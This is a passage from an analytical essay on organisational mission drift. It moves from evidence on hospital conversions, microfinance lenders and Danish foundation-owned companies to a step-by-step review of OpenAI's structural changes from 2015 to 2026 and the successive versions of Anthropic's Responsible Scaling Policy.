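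Boards also changed after conversion. In the hospitals with data on directors, the chance that the board included a doctor fell by 37.5 percentage points, and the chance that it included someone with a business or law degree rose by 26.8 points. As a result, different people judged later changes.

### New owners and self-reported quality

In a 2025 study, Sneha Kannan and colleagues compared a million emergency visits at 49 hospitals bought by private equity firms with six million at 293 similar hospitals (HealthDay, *Drop in hospital salaries, staffing reported after private equity acquisitions*, 2025). These firms buy for-profit hospitals as well as nonprofits, so the study measures the effects of pressure for profit more than those of conversion from nonprofit to for-profit. Emergency deaths rose by 13%, or about 7 per 10,000 visits, from a baseline of 52, according to Harvard Medical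 School's *Deaths rose in emergency rooms after hospitals were acquired by private equity*. Spending on emergency salaries fell by 18% relative to the other hospitals.

The data covered 2009 to 2019 and showed no significant change in intensive care deaths, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*. Another comparison, *Heart failure care and outcomes after private equity acquisition of US hospitals*, found no significant change in deaths at 41 acquired hospitals, though its confidence interval ran from a 0.4-point fall to a 1.8-point rise. In both studies, the buyers chose the hospitals and may have chosen ones whose care was already changing.

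Some measures of quality can improve when care does not. *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* examined 429 agencies that changed owners between 2016 and 2019, including 60 that converted from nonprofit or government ownership. Their star ratings rose by almost half a star in three years, helped by scores the agencies reported themselves. Hospital admissions among their patients, measured from Medicare billing records, did not change.

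### Lenders that stayed with the poor

*Financial Performance and Outreach* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2007) compared 124 microfinance lenders in 49 countries. It found that lenders could serve poor clients and make a profit, but that profit conflicted with serving the very poorest. Because it compared different lenders at one time, it couldn't show whether any lender had moved away from poor clients.

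In *Microfinance mission drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) looked for drift in data on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008. The average loan was smaller in 2007 than in 1999, even though income per person in developing countries had nearly doubled. Lending to groups and in rural areas, which both tend to reach poorer people, also grew, but fewer lenders made a point of serving women. Loans were larger at lenders with higher profits per client, but high costs per client mattered more, so inefficiency was more likely to lead to drift than the pursuit of profit.

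Their data came from agencies that rate lenders, and lenders seek a rating mainly to attract outside funding, so rated lenders may differ from the rest. Each rating also covered only about four years, so the comparison between 1999 and 2007 is mostly between different lenders.

D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues (2016), in *From NGOs to banks*, followed 66 lenders that changed from charities to shareholder-owned companies between 1993 and 2011. Few lenders had made this change by 2006, but by 2010 the converted lenders served almost a quarter of all microfinance borrowers. D'Espallier and colleagues used each lender's record as a charity to forecast its later path, and treated any departure from the forecast as the effect of the change. They did not use a comparison group.

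Interest income fell from 39.5% of loans to 33.6%, and D'Espallier and colleagues attributed 3.9 points of this drop to the change of legal form. That estimate is too high if competition was driving down interest rates faster than the forecasts allowed for. The average loan rose from $566 to $1,368, with the sharpest rise around the year of the change, and the average number of depositors grew from about 8,000 to 53,000. D'Espallier and colleagues also review an earlier comparison of 25 lenders that changed legal form with 25 that didn't, which found that those that changed had more clients, larger loans and a smaller share of women.

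A lender's average interest rate can fall even if no borrower gets a lower rate. A lender that charges 50% on small loans and 30% on large ones can lower its average by making more large loans.

### Why loan size is a disputed measure

Most of these studies use average loan size to judge whom a lender serves, since poor people usually borrow small amounts. Armendáriz and Szafarz adopt this assumption only "for the sake of argument". CGAP's *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?* calls the measure rough, because a client's first few loans mostly reflect how much the lender will risk on a stranger. Clients who repay get larger loans, so a lender's average can rise while it keeps the same clients. At Compartamos, the average rose partly because the lender removed a low limit on first loans.

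The average loan also rises when a lender adds richer clients without dropping any poor ones. If a lender with 10,000 clients who each borrow $200 adds 5,000 shopkeepers who each borrow $2,000, its average loan rises from $200 to $800. If the shopkeepers' interest pays for more small loans, the lender may be serving its mission better than before.

Loan size also doesn't measure price, which was the main complaint against Compartamos. Mersland and Strøm suggest counting the clients below a poverty line, or looking only at loans to new clients. Either would be a better measure, but few lenders collected data on client poverty, and the size of loans to new clients still depends on the lender's loan limits.

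### Companies that foundations own

A nonprofit can also keep control of a business instead of selling it. In Denmark, foundations control several of the largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Typically, a founder gave a foundation a controlling block of shares. Under its charter, the foundation usually has a duty to look after the company and to spend some of the dividends on causes such as science.

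In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and three colleagues compared foundation-owned Danish companies with companies under other ownership. The foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Founders are more likely to set up a foundation for a company that has already succeeded, which may explain part of the difference in survival.

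This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants a foundation to control an AI developer, as OpenAI's does, but a company can survive for a century without keeping its original purpose. Also, a brewery's foundation mostly wants the brewery to keep brewing profitably, so its purpose and its profits rarely conflict. An AI developer's foundation might have to stop a profitable product because it is unsafe, and a company's long survival is no evidence that its foundation would do so.

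The Danish companies also had time to grow from their own profits. Carlsberg's foundation dates from 1876, while OpenAI began in 2015 and has always depended on outside money. Carlsberg's history suggests that a need for capital can loosen a foundation's rules. In 2007, when Carlsberg was preparing to buy its British rival Scottish & Newcastle, the foundation changed its charter so that it no longer had to own a majority of the share capital, though it kept a majority of the votes. An AI developer may need to raise money on that scale every year, and its foundation would be asked to loosen its rules each time.

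Control without owners can also protect poor managers. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025), in *Control Without Ownership*, found that American nonprofit hospitals had larger boards than for-profit ones, with more employee members and less industry expertise. Their chief executives' pay and job security depended less on results. Nonprofits with poor finances were half as likely as for-profits to be taken over. This evidence supports foundation control as a defence against takeovers, but gives little reason to think a foundation's board will notice its own managers drifting from the mission.

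### How the averages and the case histories can both be right

Interest rates fell on average when charities became lending companies, although Compartamos's rates shocked people who had supported it. The sale of edX ended its nonprofit status, but nine in ten hospitals never converted, and those that did often gave much the same care afterwards.

An average across organizations ignores their size. The median lender that D'Espallier and colleagues studied had about 16,600 borrowers, and Compartamos had more than 900,000 by 2008, but each lender counts once in the average. The average can therefore be accurate for lenders without showing what happened to most borrowers.

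An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose 100 lenders each make loans of $300. If 20 double their loans to $600 and the other 80 cut theirs to $225, the average is still $300. A researcher would correctly report no average drift, even though an investigator who visited one of the 20 would find a lot of it.

The most important difference is that most of these studies begin only a few years before conversion, so any earlier drift counts as normal. A researcher who compared the two years before the tutoring charity's 2020 sale with the two years after might find that a tenth of places were free in both periods and conclude that the sale had done no harm. A historian who began with the 2004 charter would find that the charity had lost most of its free places before the sale. To measure that kind of drift, researchers would have to follow each organization for decades from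 its founding promise, whether or not it ever converted.

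## OpenAI from 2015 to 2026, step by step

Anyone can compare OpenAI's later conduct with the promise its founders published when they announced it on 11 December 2015. OpenAI (2015) described a nonprofit research company that would advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It hoped to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders", promised to encourage its researchers to publish, and said donors had committed $1 billion. In June 2026, valued at $852 billion, OpenAI filed the first paperwork to sell shares to the public.

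The founding announcement on OpenAI's website has changed since 2015. The founders now hope that AI will be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015) copied the original into *OpenAI Announced* the day it was published, and that version of the sentence ends "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from the website a day later. Someone has since removed "safely" without changing the 2015 date. The edit may only have tidied an awkward sentence, but a researcher who took the baseline from the website today would get the wrong wording.

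In 2018 OpenAI added a second founding text, its Charter, in which it defined its mission as making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. By AGI it meant largely independent systems that do most economically valuable work better than people can. OpenAI accepted a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, a duty to put humanity's interests first. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Critics and supporters call this the stop-and-assist clause.

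| Date | Decision | Who approved it | Reason given at the time | Founding words it touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2015 | Founders announce a nonprofit laboratory | The founders | Research free of financial obligations can focus on human benefit | The baseline |
| 2018 | Charter | Not named | Two years of refining the strategy | 2015: researchers will publish (the Charter expects less publishing) |
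| Mar 2019 | A capped-profit company takes over most of the staff | Not named; Brockman and Sutskever announce it | Computing and staff will cost billions | 2015: "rather than shareholders" |
| 2019–2024 | Microsoft invests $1 billion, then more than $13 billion in all | Not named | The same | 2015: "free from financial obligations" |
| 2020 | First commercial product | Not named | Investors need to see revenue before AGI | 2019: "not commercial products" |
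| Nov 2023 | The board fires Sam Altman, who returns within days | The nonprofit's board | He was not "consistently candid" | Charter: duty to humanity |
| Jan 2024 | The usage policy drops its ban on "military and warfare" uses | Not named | Clearer rules; some security work fits the mission | Charter: avoid uses that "harm humanity" |
| Dec 2024 | Plan to end the nonprofit's control | The board, still considering it | Investors want ordinary shares | 2019: the nonprofit's board controls the company |
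| May 2025 | The nonprofit will keep control; the profit cap will go | The board | Talks with civic leaders and two attorneys general | The same; 2015: "rather than shareholders" |
| 28 Oct 2025 | Recapitalization: everyone holds ordinary shares | The board, unanimously | A simpler structure that can raise capital | 2015: "rather than shareholders" |
| June 2026 | Confidential filing to go public | Not named | It gives OpenAI the option to list sooner | 2015: no "need to generate financial return" |

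In its announcements, OpenAI named the body responsible for only four of the ten decisions after 2015, and each time it was the board. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the directors compared the other six with the founding texts, or even voted on them.

The 2020 product was a commercial pivot that followed directly from the previous step. In 2019 OpenAI expected to work only on technology and to figure out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI". A year later it needed more capital and had to show investors that the technology could earn money sooner. OpenAI (2024) added that it learned from the product how different safety is outside the laboratory, and that the product let the public benefit before AGI.

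A small edit to OpenAI's usage rules cleared the way for larger steps into military work. The Intercept reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had removed "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses, though a ban on developing or using weapons remained. OpenAI said it wanted rules that were easy to remember and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency to protect open-source software. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril on systems to counter drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The old rule would at least have forced someone to argue for an exception. The Charter's promise to avoid harming humanity was too broad to settle whether either deal was acceptable.

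### The profit cap and what replaced it

In March 2019, OpenAI created a company that let investors and employees earn a return up to a fixed multiple of their stake. Any return above that belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. OpenAI (2019) set the multiple at 100 for the first round and expected it to be lower in later rounds. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came before their own financial interest.

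An investor who put $10 million into the first round could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If her share of the profits came to $400 million, she would keep it all. If it came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would get $2 billion of it. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, the outcome that worried its leaders. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former employees, quotes Altman saying in 2020 that a company with AGI might capture nearly all the value in the future, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

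In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the profit cap with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to acquire more shares, which becomes valuable if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

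To compare the two arrangements, suppose that investors and employees could have received $200 billion in total before reaching their caps, and that the company paid them first. The $200 billion is invented, and the comparison ignores the warrant. If the company paid out $100 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap and would receive $26 billion from its 26% stake. If the company paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $800 billion under the cap and would receive $260 billion from its stake. It would need to own 80% of the company to match the old arrangement at that level. The two arrangements are equal at about $270 billion. The change gave the nonprofit a much safer income but took away most of what it would have received if the company became extremely successful.

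Altman explained the decision in a letter that OpenAI (2025) published in May of that year. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. Competition would make it harder for any one company to capture everything. But then the cap would rarely have cost investors anything, and they were determined to get rid of it. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, notes that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless it became a business without caps.

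### The board fires its chief executive

The nonprofit's board had the legal power to fire the chief executive of the company it controlled. In November 2023 it fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. After staff threatened to resign, he was reinstated within days, and two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

It is less clear that the directors were defending the mission. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, cites a later report in *The Wall Street Journal* that executives had collected dozens of examples of Altman's alleged lies, including a false statement that the legal department had approved a release without safety testing. But when OpenAI announced the findings of a review by the law firm WilmerHale in March 2024, it attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety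 or the pace of development. The two accounts are compatible, because a board can't supervise safety if it can't trust what its chief executive tells it.

The firing was the board's only serious use of its power, and it reminded investors that directors with no duty to them could remove the person they had backed. According to *Obsolete*, investors then began to demand an end to the nonprofit's control. By April 2025, OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion of a $40 billion funding round if it did not restructure by the end of the year. Investors in the earlier $6.6 billion round could ask for their money back with 10% interest if it did not restructure by October 2026.

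### Giving up control, then keeping it

Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, a public benefit corporation would run its business. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, saw "red flags" in the plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports his worry that a rich nonprofit on the side would leave the business free to become a normal company. A former employee told Obsolete to imagine that a charity devoted to making nuclear technology benefit humanity had controlled the Manhattan Project in 1943, and asked what price would justify selling that control.

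OpenAI withdrew the central part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose conditions shaped the final terms. Not for Private Gain's *November update* contrasts the outcome with the original proposal of December 2024, in which the nonprofit would have had no explicit connection to AI safety or security. The critics won a great deal relative to that proposal, but a cumulative review would compare the outcome with what OpenAI had actually promised. In May 2023 Altman told Congress what safeguards OpenAI's structure contained. The table compares his list with the arrangements since October 2025.

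| Safeguard in Altman's 2023 testimony | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit fully controls the company | Kept: the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time |
| Directors must serve the mission first | Kept for the Foundation; the company's board must also consider shareholders, except on safety and security |
| Most directors are independent | Kept: seven of the Foundation's eight directors, by OpenAI's count |
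| Profits are capped | Gone |
| AGI is reserved for the nonprofit to govern | Weakened: Microsoft has access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, until 2032 |

The last entry comes from Fortune (2025), which also put Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion.

Ebrahim argues that the nonprofit gave up nearly three quarters of its control when it accepted a 26% stake. This confuses ownership with control, because the Foundation's right to appoint directors doesn't depend on how many shares it holds. He raises a stronger objection when he asks how the two boards can oversee each other. At the time of the recapitalization, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI promised that one of them would leave the company's board within a year.

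### The mission in the tax filings

American nonprofits describe their mission every year on a public tax form. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) collects all nine of OpenAI's statements.

| Tax year | Mission | Wording on safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, and openly share plans | "safe AI technology" | Yes |
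| 2018, 2019 | The same, without the promise to share plans | "safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2020 | The same, without "as a whole" | "safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | "safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2022, 2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | "safely" and "safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None | No |

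The statement has had six versions, so it changed five times, not six as in the headline. Gioino also writes that "safely" was in every earlier filing, but in her own list it appears only in the filings for 2022 and 2023. The older filings promised to help the world build safe AI, which means much the same thing. The statement for 2024, which OpenAI filed in late 2025, was the first that didn't mention safety.

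Ebrahim, who drew attention to the change, reads it as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranks profits above safety. His more careful argument is that if neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions safety, it will be hard to hold either board accountable for it. OpenAI had said in an interim statement that the company's charter would require the mission to guide safety decisions. That gives some protection, but only to the extent that the mission itself addresses safety.

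Gioino presents a passage from OpenAI's December 2024 post as the company's response, but the post came out more than a year before the criticism. In it, OpenAI said that it had rephrased its mission in 2019 and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", benefiting humanity. OpenAI has a fair point, since the new statement in the tax form is the mission sentence from its 2018 Charter, and that sentence doesn't contain "safely" either. In the Charter's next sentence, however, OpenAI promises to build "safe and beneficial AGI", and the tax form left that out.

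The loss of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" matters more. OpenAI had investors from 2019 and a product from 2020, yet it repeated the phrase in its filings for every year until 2023. The statement changed about five years after the conduct did, so someone who relied on the tax form to detect drift would have found nothing wrong until the change was complete.

In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which has no stop-and-assist clause. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a forecast, whereas the Charter committed OpenAI to stop competing. He also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he didn't mention the Charter or explain why the clause was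 missing.

### The dissolved safety teams

OpenAI has broken up at least three teams whose work was tied to the long-term part of its mission.

OpenAI formed the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told Bloomberg it was integrating the remaining members into its wider research to help meet its safety goals. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune*, citing unnamed sources, later reported that the team never received the promised share.

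The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. In October 2024, the team's leader, Brundage, left to do policy research with more independence, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. Ebrahim, citing the technology newsletter Platformer, writes that OpenAI has also disbanded its mission alignment team. The company called this a routine reorganization.

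OpenAI also reorganized the group that handled catastrophic risks. Obsolete reported in April 2025 that the group's leader had stepped down less than nine months after OpenAI reassigned his predecessor. An OpenAI spokesperson said that an internal Safety Advisory Group now handled safety governance and that the preparedness work was spread across teams.

Dissolving a team doesn't necessarily end its work, and spreading safety researchers among the people who build products could give them more influence. OpenAI hasn't published how many people or how much computing power it devoted to the same problems before and after each change, which would show whether the work continued. The promise to Superalignment is the most useful evidence because it included a number. In the other cases, each change followed a particular departure or reorganization and came with a reason that concerned only that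 team. This pattern is typical of both drift and ordinary management.

### What the founders wanted

Some of the founders were thinking about money from the start. Not for Private Gain quotes a 2015 email in which Altman suggested a nonprofit whose staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". In a timeline published during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI (2024) says that Musk questioned the nonprofit form in November 2015, a month before the launch. None of this shows that anyone planned a conversion. In 2017 Altman publicly explained the nonprofit form by saying "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

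By then the private discussions were moving the other way. According to OpenAI's timeline, the founders realized in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars, and that summer they agreed with Musk that the next step was a for-profit company. Musk then asked for majority ownership, absolute control and to be chief executive. In September he registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, and OpenAI rejected his terms the same month. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that two other founders had told him he would have too much power.

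Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its first years, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a shared plan for a nonprofit. During the 2017 dispute he wrote that he would stop paying until the others made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was providing "free funding for you to create a startup", according to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*. Over the following months Altman and Brockman assured him of their commitment to the nonprofit. But on 6 November 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", apparently short for a benefit corporation. In the next passage, quoted by Tom's Hardware, he decided that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, since "if, three months later, we're doing B-Corp, then it was a lie".

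In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who let the case go to trial, found that these notes could support a claim of fraud. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) points out that they also have innocent readings, such as that Brockman might have been refusing to make a promise he expected to break. That is harder to believe if he later gave Musk the assurance anyway, as the judge's summary of the evidence indicates.

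OpenAI says that nobody promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not have control. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI also argues that he never treated it as an independent nonprofit. For example, he asked it in early 2017 to send researchers to help with Tesla's self-driving software, then hired one of them. Since 2023 he has run a competitor, xAI. In an earlier ruling, Gonzalez Rogers called the question of whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust "a toss-up" and saw evidence that he had considered converting OpenAI himself, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

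At the 2026 trial, Musk testified that he had supported a for-profit entity but objected to "stealing the charity", as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no single person should control AGI. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Brockman valued his stake at about $30 billion. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle which account is right.

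Both sides therefore agree that Musk took part in serious discussions about a for-profit company within two years of the founding. They disagree about whether the company would serve the nonprofit or overshadow it, and about who would run it. In their joint statement of December 2015, the founders publicly rejected building value for shareholders. By the autumn of 2017, Musk, Altman and Brockman had all changed their minds to some degree, but the public didn't find out until 2019.

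### Did the mission need the capital?

OpenAI has defended nearly every step as necessary for its mission. It argues that an organization must be among those building AGI to influence how it turns out. Building AGI takes enormous computing power, which donations can't pay for, so the mission requires investors, who need a return.

The evidence is fairly strong that donations alone could not have paid for OpenAI's work. The donors committed $1 billion in 2015, but OpenAI counts $137 million in cash donations, plus discounts and credits for computing. In 2019 it estimated that AGI would cost about $10 billion, and by May 2025 Altman was writing of hundreds of billions. The Allen Institute for AI, founded in 2014, has remained a nonprofit and publishes its models openly, but it has not matched the largest companies' systems.

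The claim that OpenAI has to build AGI itself is weaker. The Charter supports it in one place, where OpenAI says it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". But under the Charter, the mission is also fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others reach the goal. Not for Private Gain quotes Brockman as saying, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI". An organization that took this literally might have stayed small and worked on safety, or helped another developer. It is hard to know whether it would have had any influence.

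The need for capital also explains some steps better than others. It explains the creation of the capped-profit company in 2019 well. It explains the plan to end nonprofit control poorly, because OpenAI dropped that plan and could still raise money. According to Ebrahim, SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the recapitalization. The need for capital partly explains the end of the cap, since the capped structure had attracted more than $13 billion from Microsoft but later investors refused to accept it. It does not obviously explain why OpenAI deleted "safely" from its mission statement.

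OpenAI gave its need for capital as a reason for change in 2019, 2024 and 2025. Each round of funding paid for more powerful systems, which cost more to improve and to run for the public, so OpenAI soon needed a larger sum on terms closer to an ordinary company's. An organization can move a long way by following an argument that is sound at every step but includes no stopping point.

### Which reading fits

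The two largest departures from the 2015 announcement came in March 2019, when OpenAI took on investors, and October 2025, when it gave them ordinary shares. OpenAI announced both openly, but they were more than six years and several other decisions apart, so the easiest reading to reject is that OpenAI made a single open change.

The evidence from 2017 to 2019 fits a deliberate plan. Brockman's notes and the summer talks show that the leaders wanted a for-profit company well before they announced one. Todor Markov, a former employee, went further in a court declaration quoted by Obsolete, describing the Charter as "something to attract and retain idealistic talent". That would mean the whole history was planned, but the 2019 rules count against his view. They capped profits, kept the nonprofit in control, and let only directors without a financial stake vote when investors' interests conflicted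 with the mission. People who already meant to issue ordinary shares had little reason to write restrictions that would take them a year of negotiation to loosen, unless they needed them to reassure donors and staff. Markov's view is an inference from the outcome, and the 2017 notes concern a much smaller step than the one OpenAI took in 2025.

From 2019 to 2024 the record looks most like drift in the strict sense. Investors made revenue necessary, products brought in more investors, and employees acquired shares they could sell. By November 2023 investors and employees could together undo a board decision. Of the eight directors in March 2019, only Altman and Adam D'Angelo were on the board in October 2025. Most of the changes in this period came with a reason tied to an immediate problem, such as the price of computing or an unclear rule.

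Unlike the tutoring charity's trustees, OpenAI's leaders kept returning to the mission and used it to explain their larger steps, but their view of what it required changed. In 2015 they thought it required freedom from investors, in 2019 investors with capped returns, and by 2025 ordinary shareholders. Each view was a modest revision of the one before, as with Gandhi's pills. Some of this was learning, because the founders had underestimated the cost of computing. But the cap was there because unlimited returns for investors seemed dangerous, and they learned nothing between 2019 and 2025 that made such returns safer.

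The events since December 2024 are deliberate steps that OpenAI announced and outsiders partly reversed. One of them, the decision not to go public in 2026, appears to go against OpenAI's commercial interest. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported in June that the company wanted the option of going public but had not set a date. In September Altman ruled out 2026, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of concerns about AI safety. He told *Fortune* that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure for moments like this, when it might have to decide against its shareholders' interests. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, recalls that OpenAI was already leaning toward a delay in June, when markets were choppy and SpaceX's newly listed shares had fallen sharply after an early jump. If OpenAI sells shares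 as soon as the market improves, with the safety problems Altman cited still unsolved, market conditions will look like the better explanation for the delay.

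## Comparing versions of written commitments at Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's tax filings lagged years behind its conduct. Anthropic's record allows a better test of what comparing successive texts can reveal, because the company has published nine dated versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, with a log of the changes.

The policy is a safety framework, a public document in which a developer sets out the safeguards that each dangerous capability requires. Anthropic sorted the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Level 2 applied to the chatbots of 2023. Level 3 would apply once a model could, for example, help people make biological weapons. It required stronger filters on the model's answers and better protection against model theft. Anthropic promised to pause the training or release of more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place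 first.

That promise is specific enough to serve as a baseline, since employees, at least, would know if Anthropic broke it.

### Nine versions

The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the update notes on Anthropic's website (2026). For version 3.0, it also draws on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

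| Version | Added or tightened | Loosened or dropped | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, Sept 2023 | The baseline | – | New risks could emerge quickly |
| 2.0, Oct 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Full tests every six months instead of three; general requirements replace fixed test methods | Frequent tests were rushed, and fixed methods went out of date |
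| 2.1, Mar 2025 | A threshold for models that help state weapons programmes | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | – | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | The main threats at Level 3 don't depend on insiders stealing a model |
| 3.0, Feb 2026 | Regular risk reports; public safety goals; a promise to match competitors' better safeguards at similar cost | Promise to pause; several future safeguards become advice to the whole industry | One company can't make the industry safe by stopping |
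| 3.1, Apr 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause | A broad reading of the research threshold | Readers found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, Apr 2026 | Anthropic's trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | – | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons; revised rules for updates between reports | Unclear | The threshold should follow the threat more closely |
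| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a report | Narrower research threshold; at least 200 employees see unredacted reports, instead of all with regular clearance | The threshold is hard to define; the company has grown |

Under the current policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Most versions tightened some rules and loosened others, so the table shows no steady trend. Counting the entries would mislead, because dropping the promise to pause matters more than everything else in the table.

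### Changes that were easy to miss

The changelog leaves out some changes. In version 1.0, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Williams and Freund point out that version 2.0 widened this exception. Anthropic might now lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent ones, and would then press the American government to regulate. The log for version 2.0 has eleven entries on what Anthropic called the most notable changes, and none of them covers the exception.

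From October 2024, the promise to pause depended partly on what competitors did. Readers could easily have missed this exception, which was in a footnote. In the opening summaries of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Someone who compared only the summaries would have found no change until February 2026.

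In version 1.0, Anthropic also promised to define its tests for Level 4 before it trained a Level 3 model. This would have stopped it from deciding what counted as dangerous when it already had the model and wanted to sell it. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, says in *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* (2025) that Anthropic removed the promise in October 2024 without announcing it. The log supports him, since the entry for version 2.0 doesn't cover the removal. In the entry for version 2.1, five months later, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" such a commitment. In its shorter website note on version 2.1, it described the new promise, to reconsider the thresholds at each upgrade, but not the old one.

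Samin also objects to version 2.2. Anthropic changed its security standard on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4, its first model under Level 3, eight days later. The new wording no longer required Level 3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. It reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. The argument is respectable, and Anthropic logged the change. But leaving out insiders made the standard easier to meet, and a company that will soon have to meet a standard is poorly placed to judge whether to relax it.

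A review that Anthropic published with version 2.0 shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Anthropic found four areas where it had fallen short of the letter of the policy. One round of tests had finished three days late, and the new version extended the interval from three months to six. Some tests were not designed to show the required safety margin, and the new version replaced the fixed margin with a general requirement. Anthropic judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk and said that the three-month rule had encouraged rushed work. Both claims are plausible, and few companies publish such a list. But if a company relaxes each rule it misses, it could eventually comply with all its rules without having improved its practices.

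Samin's broader charge is that Anthropic's leaders told early supporters they would not push the frontier (the limit of what AI can do) and then pushed it. Comparing versions can't settle this, because the assurances he describes were mostly private. Anthropic's present answer is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where Dario Amodei, the chief executive, accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field but argues that a leading company has more power to make competitors adopt good practices.

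Samin also criticized agreements that stopped some departing employees from disparaging Anthropic. On this issue, Anthropic moved back toward the baseline. In 2024 a co-founder acknowledged the agreements and said the company was removing them, and its current policy forbids any non-disparagement clause that would stop someone from raising safety concerns.

### What replaced the promise to pause

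In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept the Level 3 safeguards as its own commitments. Stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop government hackers from stealing a model, became recommendations for the industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

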